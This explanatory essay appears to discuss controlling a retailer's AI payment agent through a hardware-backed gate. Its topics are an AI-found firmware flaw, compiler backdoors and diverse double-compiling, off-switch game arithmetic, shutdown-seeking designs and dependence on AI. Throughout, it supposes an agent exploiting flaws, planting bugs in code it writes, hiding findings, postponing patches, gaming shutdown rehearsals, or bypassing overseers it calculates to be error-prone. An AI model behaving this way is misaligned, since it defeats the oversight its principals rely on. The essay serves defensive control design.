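The retailer will probably replace its agent with a stronger model every year or so, while the gate, the server beneath it and the two directors stay much the same. Premise 8 requires the other seven premises to hold throughout. A stronger agent might find flaws that the reviewers missed, or add new ones to trusted code it helps write. It might have more to gain from bypassing the gate. It might also become so useful that the directors never dare to stop it.

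### A flaw that went unnoticed for 18 years

EDK II, the open-source basis of most firmware, includes code for starting a machine over a network instead of from its own disk, which companies use to set up many servers at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces a mistake in that code to April 2008. The code copies incoming error messages into a fixed-size buffer but miscalculates their length, so an oversized message overwrites adjacent memory.

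An attacker needs no password to exploit the flaw (CVE-2026-97631), but has to reach the machine while it is booting over the network. The attacker can always crash the machine, and one who knows its exact firmware version may be able to run code on it before the operating system loads. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

People had many chances to find the flaw. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had tested it. In 2010 developers carried the mistake into new code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains that network booting originally used a few simple protocols that could fit on a network card, and that IPv6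 added many more. Nine other flaws in the IPv6 code became public in January 2024. By then the package containing that code had lacked a designated maintainer for about six months.

Google's firmware security team found the mistake in May 2026, using a review system built on Gemini models. Before an engineer sees any suspected flaws, the system compares them with one another, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach them. In a laboratory, the team used this mistake to disable the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still switched on.

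An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, working only from the code, without crash reports or testing tools. Faisal reports that it examined how the copying step would handle an abnormally large error message. Anthropic sees the two discoveries as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. Anyone who meant to exploit it would have had no reason to tell TianoCore.

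The limits on this attack protect the retailer better against strangers than against its own agent. A stranger has to get onto the local network and attack a server during the few seconds or minutes it takes to start, but the agent is already on that network, decides when the servers restart and probably keeps a list of their firmware versions. Models have worked around restrictions in tests, so the directors can't assume that an agent wouldn't exploit such a flaw. They can protect the gate from this flaw by starting it from its own disk and turning off network booting. But they would have had to do so before 2026, when nobody had yet told them that the code was faulty.

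### Discovery speed and repair speed

AI-assisted searches of start-up code had needed much more human direction a year earlier. In early 2025, Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant alongside fuzzing and manual review to look for flaws in bootloaders. Copilot suggested which areas were likely to have flaws, and the researchers chose the code that reads file systems. When they asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in one file, three were false alarms and one was not exploitable. The fifth was real, and searching for the same pattern elsewhere helped them find more. The researchers disclosed 20 vulnerabilities, 11 in GRUB2 and nine in two bootloaders for embedded devices. Microsoft estimated that the AI had saved about a week of work.

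By 2026 reviewers were confirming about nine in ten of the serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported. The figure isn't strictly comparable with Copilot's one in five, because the code and the tests were different. But specialists have noticed the change in their own work. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, found several flaws in the Linux kernel that attackers could exploit remotely. He said of such flaws, "I have never found one of these in my life before."

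The same models also write repairs. For the EDK II flaw, Anthropic's model produced a fix, tests for it, versions for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked the work, and TianoCore refined the fix and merged it on 15 October. That was about six weeks after the model found the flaw and about five months after Google found it.

The merged fix didn't protect a server until the manufacturer had added it to that model's firmware and the owner had installed the update. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE listed fixed versions dated 11 to 13 November. Other manufacturers' updates were still arriving in December, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Meanwhile, anyone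 could find the flaw by comparing the old and new source code. By 2 December, three public collections of code for exploiting it had reportedly appeared, though nobody had reported a real attack (ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026)).

Human checking takes time as well. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89* gives the dates for a flaw that Mythos Preview found in U-Boot, one of the two embedded bootloaders Microsoft had examined. Anthropic logged the flaw on 30 March 2026. An outside security firm assessed it, and the maintainer received the report on 8 May, 39 days after the flaw was logged. The patch came out 29 days later, on 6 June.

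A simple formula shows why slow repairs matter more as discovery speeds up:

- average number of open flaws known to attackers = flaws they find per year × years each stays open

Suppose attackers find two usable flaws a year in a server's firmware and each stays open for three months (invented figures). An average of 0.5 flaws is then open at any time, so the attackers have a way in about half the time or a little less. If AI helps them find flaws ten times as fast and repairs still take three months, the average rises to five. Manufacturers and owners would have to finish each repair in about nine days to bring it back to 0.5.

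The formula leaves out the possibility that defenders could find nearly all the flaws in old code, since the number is limited, and leave attackers with little to discover. A thorough search might achieve this for a small program that rarely changes, such as the gate. It is less likely to work for firmware, because manufacturers keep adding code, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out flaws that a later model could find. *BTS 80 Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities*, a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, also suggests that AI will probably speed up discovery more than repair. According to the podcast, owners often have to install a large update to fix a few flaws, and the rest of the update can change settings or break something else.

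It also matters who has the stronger model. Anthropic found the EDK II flaw with an unreleased model, which the retailer could not have rented. If the retailer always uses the best model on the market as its agent, it has no better model to check the gate with. It could ask the agent to check, but an untrusted agent might not report everything it found. A somewhat weaker model from another company would be a safer reviewer, but it might miss flaws that the agent would find. The agent should not manage the gate's firmware updates either, since it could leave a flaw open just by postponing one.

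### The tools that build the gate

A stronger agent may not need to find a flaw if it can put one there. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, described how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler that somebody alters so that it recognises two programs:

1. When it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
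2. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both of these alterations to the copy.

The person can then restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but the altered compiler will pass the alterations on to every version built with it. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He warned that the same trick would be harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

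If such a compiler built the retailer's gate, reading all three thousand lines of the gate's source would not reveal the problem. The directors would approve the hash of the finished program, secure boot would start it, and the chip would attest it correctly.

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this in 2005 and proved in his 2009 dissertation that it works, under stated assumptions. He called it diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, which can be slow and basic as long as it does not contain the same hidden alteration. To test a suspect compiler that was built from its own source code, a checker does the following:

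1. Compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result differs from the suspect byte for byte, because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new result with the suspect.

The two files in step 3 must be identical if the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, the compilers used in steps 1 and 2 translated faithfully, and the process involves no randomness. A hidden alteration in the suspect would appear as a difference between the files, unless the second compiler produced the same alteration. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

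Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to ordinary programs. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because the tools record the time or process files in a different order. Debian and other software projects have worked for years to remove such differences. Once the gate's build is reproducible, the retailer could have two firms build it on their own machines and compare hashes. If an intruder altered the gate on one firm's machine, the hashes would differ. But if both firms used the same corrupted compiler, they would produce the same corrupted gate with matching hashes, so the retailer would still need Wheeler's method to check the compiler.

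Both methods show that a program matches its source code. That is less reassuring when an AI system wrote the source, because the source itself may contain the flaw. Suppose the agent writes the next version of the gate and rounds amounts in a way that occasionally lets a payment exceed the ceiling. Every compiler will preserve that flaw, so reviewers would have to notice it in the source before they could judge whether it was deliberate.

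The directors could ask two unrelated models to write the gate separately, but Wheeler's comparison would not work on the results, because two correct gates can have completely different code. The directors could instead run both gates and refuse any payment for which they gave different results. This would catch a mistake only if the two gates didn't share it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Models trained on much the same text could well make more of the same mistakes than those programmers did.

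A machine-checked proof is a better answer, since the proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the code. Wheeler's method can test the compiler that builds the checker. A compiler from before language models wrote software would make a good second compiler, if it can still compile the source code. No model could have altered it, provided the directors obtained a genuine old copy.

None of this works for the agent itself. Retraining a model, even on the same data, generally produces different weights unless the company controls every source of variation. Nobody can build a second agent from a description of how the first should behave and expect the files to match.

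### When an agent has a reason to defer

The gate should hold regardless of what the agent wants, but an agent with no reason to get around it is less likely to look for flaws. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. Many goals seem to give a system a reason not to cooperate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to disable its off-switch because it can't fetch anything once it is off.

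Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues studied a way out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot has an action in mind and may take it at once, switch itself off or let a human decide. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure whether this action would provide it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case applies and decides correctly, the robot's choices are worth:

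- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- deferring: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 2 more because the human stops the action in the cases where it would do harm. A robot that was certain of the outcome would gain nothing by deferring, so in this model a robot defers because it is uncertain.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e in either case, deferring is worth:

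- 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is less than 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A robot whose only goal was to help would then do better by not asking.

Claude Code's permission requests give an idea of how close real people might come to that limit. Users refused about 3 per cent of requests, while the professional testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. If all of the users' refusals were mistakes, deferring to somebody with both error rates would be worth 9 − 9 × 0.03 − 2 × 0.864 = 7.002 to the robot, almost no more than acting alone. This is only an illustration, because it combines two different groups of people and some of the refusals were surely right.

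The limit also becomes stricter as the agent gets better at predicting what people want:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Improving the agent doesn't make its directors more accurate. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time would have a reason to bypass them if they erred on more than 2 per cent of requests.

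Whether an agent should defer depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If the bad outcome is a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time should still defer unless the human errs more than about 17 per cent of the time. An agent with good aims would therefore have most reason to consult people about the rare decisions that could go disastrously wrong. This supports reserving the directors for a few important choices, provided the agent recognises those choices.

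The game also assumes that the agent aims to give people what they want. An agent with some other aim would value the directors' approval only as far as it helped with that aim. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that even an agent designed on the game's principles may ignore a shutdown order if its designers have given it a mistaken picture of human preferences. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people have to judge well whether to shut a system down and then act on that judgment, and that they may not want to give up the system's benefits.

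### Making shutdown the goal

Nate Soares and colleagues had tried another approach in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, adjusting what the agent gains from being switched off. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent. If being switched off is worth 0, the agent has a reason to prevent it. If being switched off is worth 11, the agent has a reason to make people do it, for instance by frightening them. At exactly 10, the agent has no preference, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. They found no version that met all their requirements.

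Conitzer explores designing an agent whose primary goal is to get itself switched off and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. Designers would make switching off too hard for an agent of the intended ability, so it would settle for the work. A dangerously capable agent would manage to switch itself off. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had proposed a similar arrangement.

The design has two enclosures, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and a simple off button is just outside it. The outer enclosure is as strong as possible. In one of Conitzer's examples, an AI system shouldn't have open access to the web. The designers set up a public web page that switches the system off if anybody visits it, and tell the system about the page. If the system ever gains the ability to open web pages freely, or to persuade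 a person to open one, its easiest course is to use that ability on this page.

The retailer could adapt the idea by naming a bank account that the gate always refuses to pay, and having the agent shut down if even one cent reaches it. An agent that found a way round the gate would then have a reason to reveal it immediately, whereas a system may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous system:

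- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner enclosure.
- Developers finish testing a system at that lesser level before they try a dangerous one.
- That system does escape and press the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents them partly to show how much could go wrong. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, including some that no system has yet shown. A new model might jump straight past the warning level. Training is imprecise, so an agent might act during tests as if its goal were to shut down, then pursue a different goal in use. The developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the system. After a few rounds, the safety valve would be set too high to protect anyone.

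An agent whose goal is to be off could also cause harm. It might build other AI systems to keep itself off, or cause damage so that people would switch it off. Conitzer suggests making the button the agent's preferred method and telling it to leave everything else alone, but designers don't yet know how to specify that reliably. A less alarming problem is that the agent could spend its time trying to escape instead of paying invoices. Conitzer thinks developers could solve this, because an agent that makes good decisions would soon see that further attempts weren't worthwhile.

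No experimental results support the proposal. Its main attraction is that designers can combine it with other safeguards. The retailer's gate would still refuse forbidden payments if the agent's shutdown goal failed, and the shutdown goal might expose a weakness in the gate. The shutdown goal would be a poor replacement for the gate, though, because it depends on training having produced the right goal, and the gate was supposed to work even if training hadn't.

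### A switch too expensive to use

Even a switch that works perfectly gives the directors little authority if they can't afford to use it. Suppose they suspect that the agent is doing something that would eventually cost the company an amount H, and that stopping it for a week to investigate would cost C. If the investigation would prevent the whole loss, stopping makes financial sense only when:

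- probability that the suspicion is right > C ÷ H

The directors can lose most of their practical control while the keys, the rules and the gate stay the same, as an example with invented figures shows. In the first year, the clerks who used to approve payments still work for the company, and a week without the agent costs €20,000. If the suspected harm is €2 million, the directors should stop the agent once they think the suspicion is more than 1 per cent likely to be right. Three years later, the clerks have left, only the agent understands the servers, and a week without it costs €1 million. The directors should now stop the agent only if they think the same suspicion is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

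Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have generally had to respond to people's wishes to some extent because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems take over more of that work, institutions will have less need to respond. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or hiding a bad aim. Each decision to replace people with AI may make sense for the company involved, and a company that holds back may lose business to competitors that don't.

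One objection is that dependence need not mean a loss of control. The retailer already depends on its bank and its electricity supplier, and neither decides how it runs its business. Owners could also use AI advisers to watch over their interests. The objection is reasonable as long as the retailer can change supplier and the advisers are reliable. It is weaker if every available agent has the same fault, or if moving to another one takes months. The larger argument about society is a forecast that is hard to test before the changes it describes have happened.

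Conitzer imagines a powerful shutdown-seeking agent that fails to switch itself off for years while people come to rely on it, and then succeeds. People could go back to an earlier model, but if the shutdown depended on something new, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier model might use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends ways of shutting down that a system either finds immediately or never finds.

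The retailer can keep C low if it starts early. It could retain two people who know how to pay invoices by hand, keep written instructions for the servers and have a simpler agent ready to take over. It could also let the directors stop payments while the servers keep running, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and closing the shop. This costs money every year and produces nothing customers would notice, so it is an obvious thing to cut when the company needs to save money.

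Rehearsals would show whether the arrangements work. If the directors stopped the agent for one ordinary working day every three months, they would find out how much of the business still runs and which instructions are out of date. They should choose the dates themselves and keep them from the agent, because an agent that knew them in advance could pay the urgent invoices the day before and make the company look less dependent on the agent than it is.
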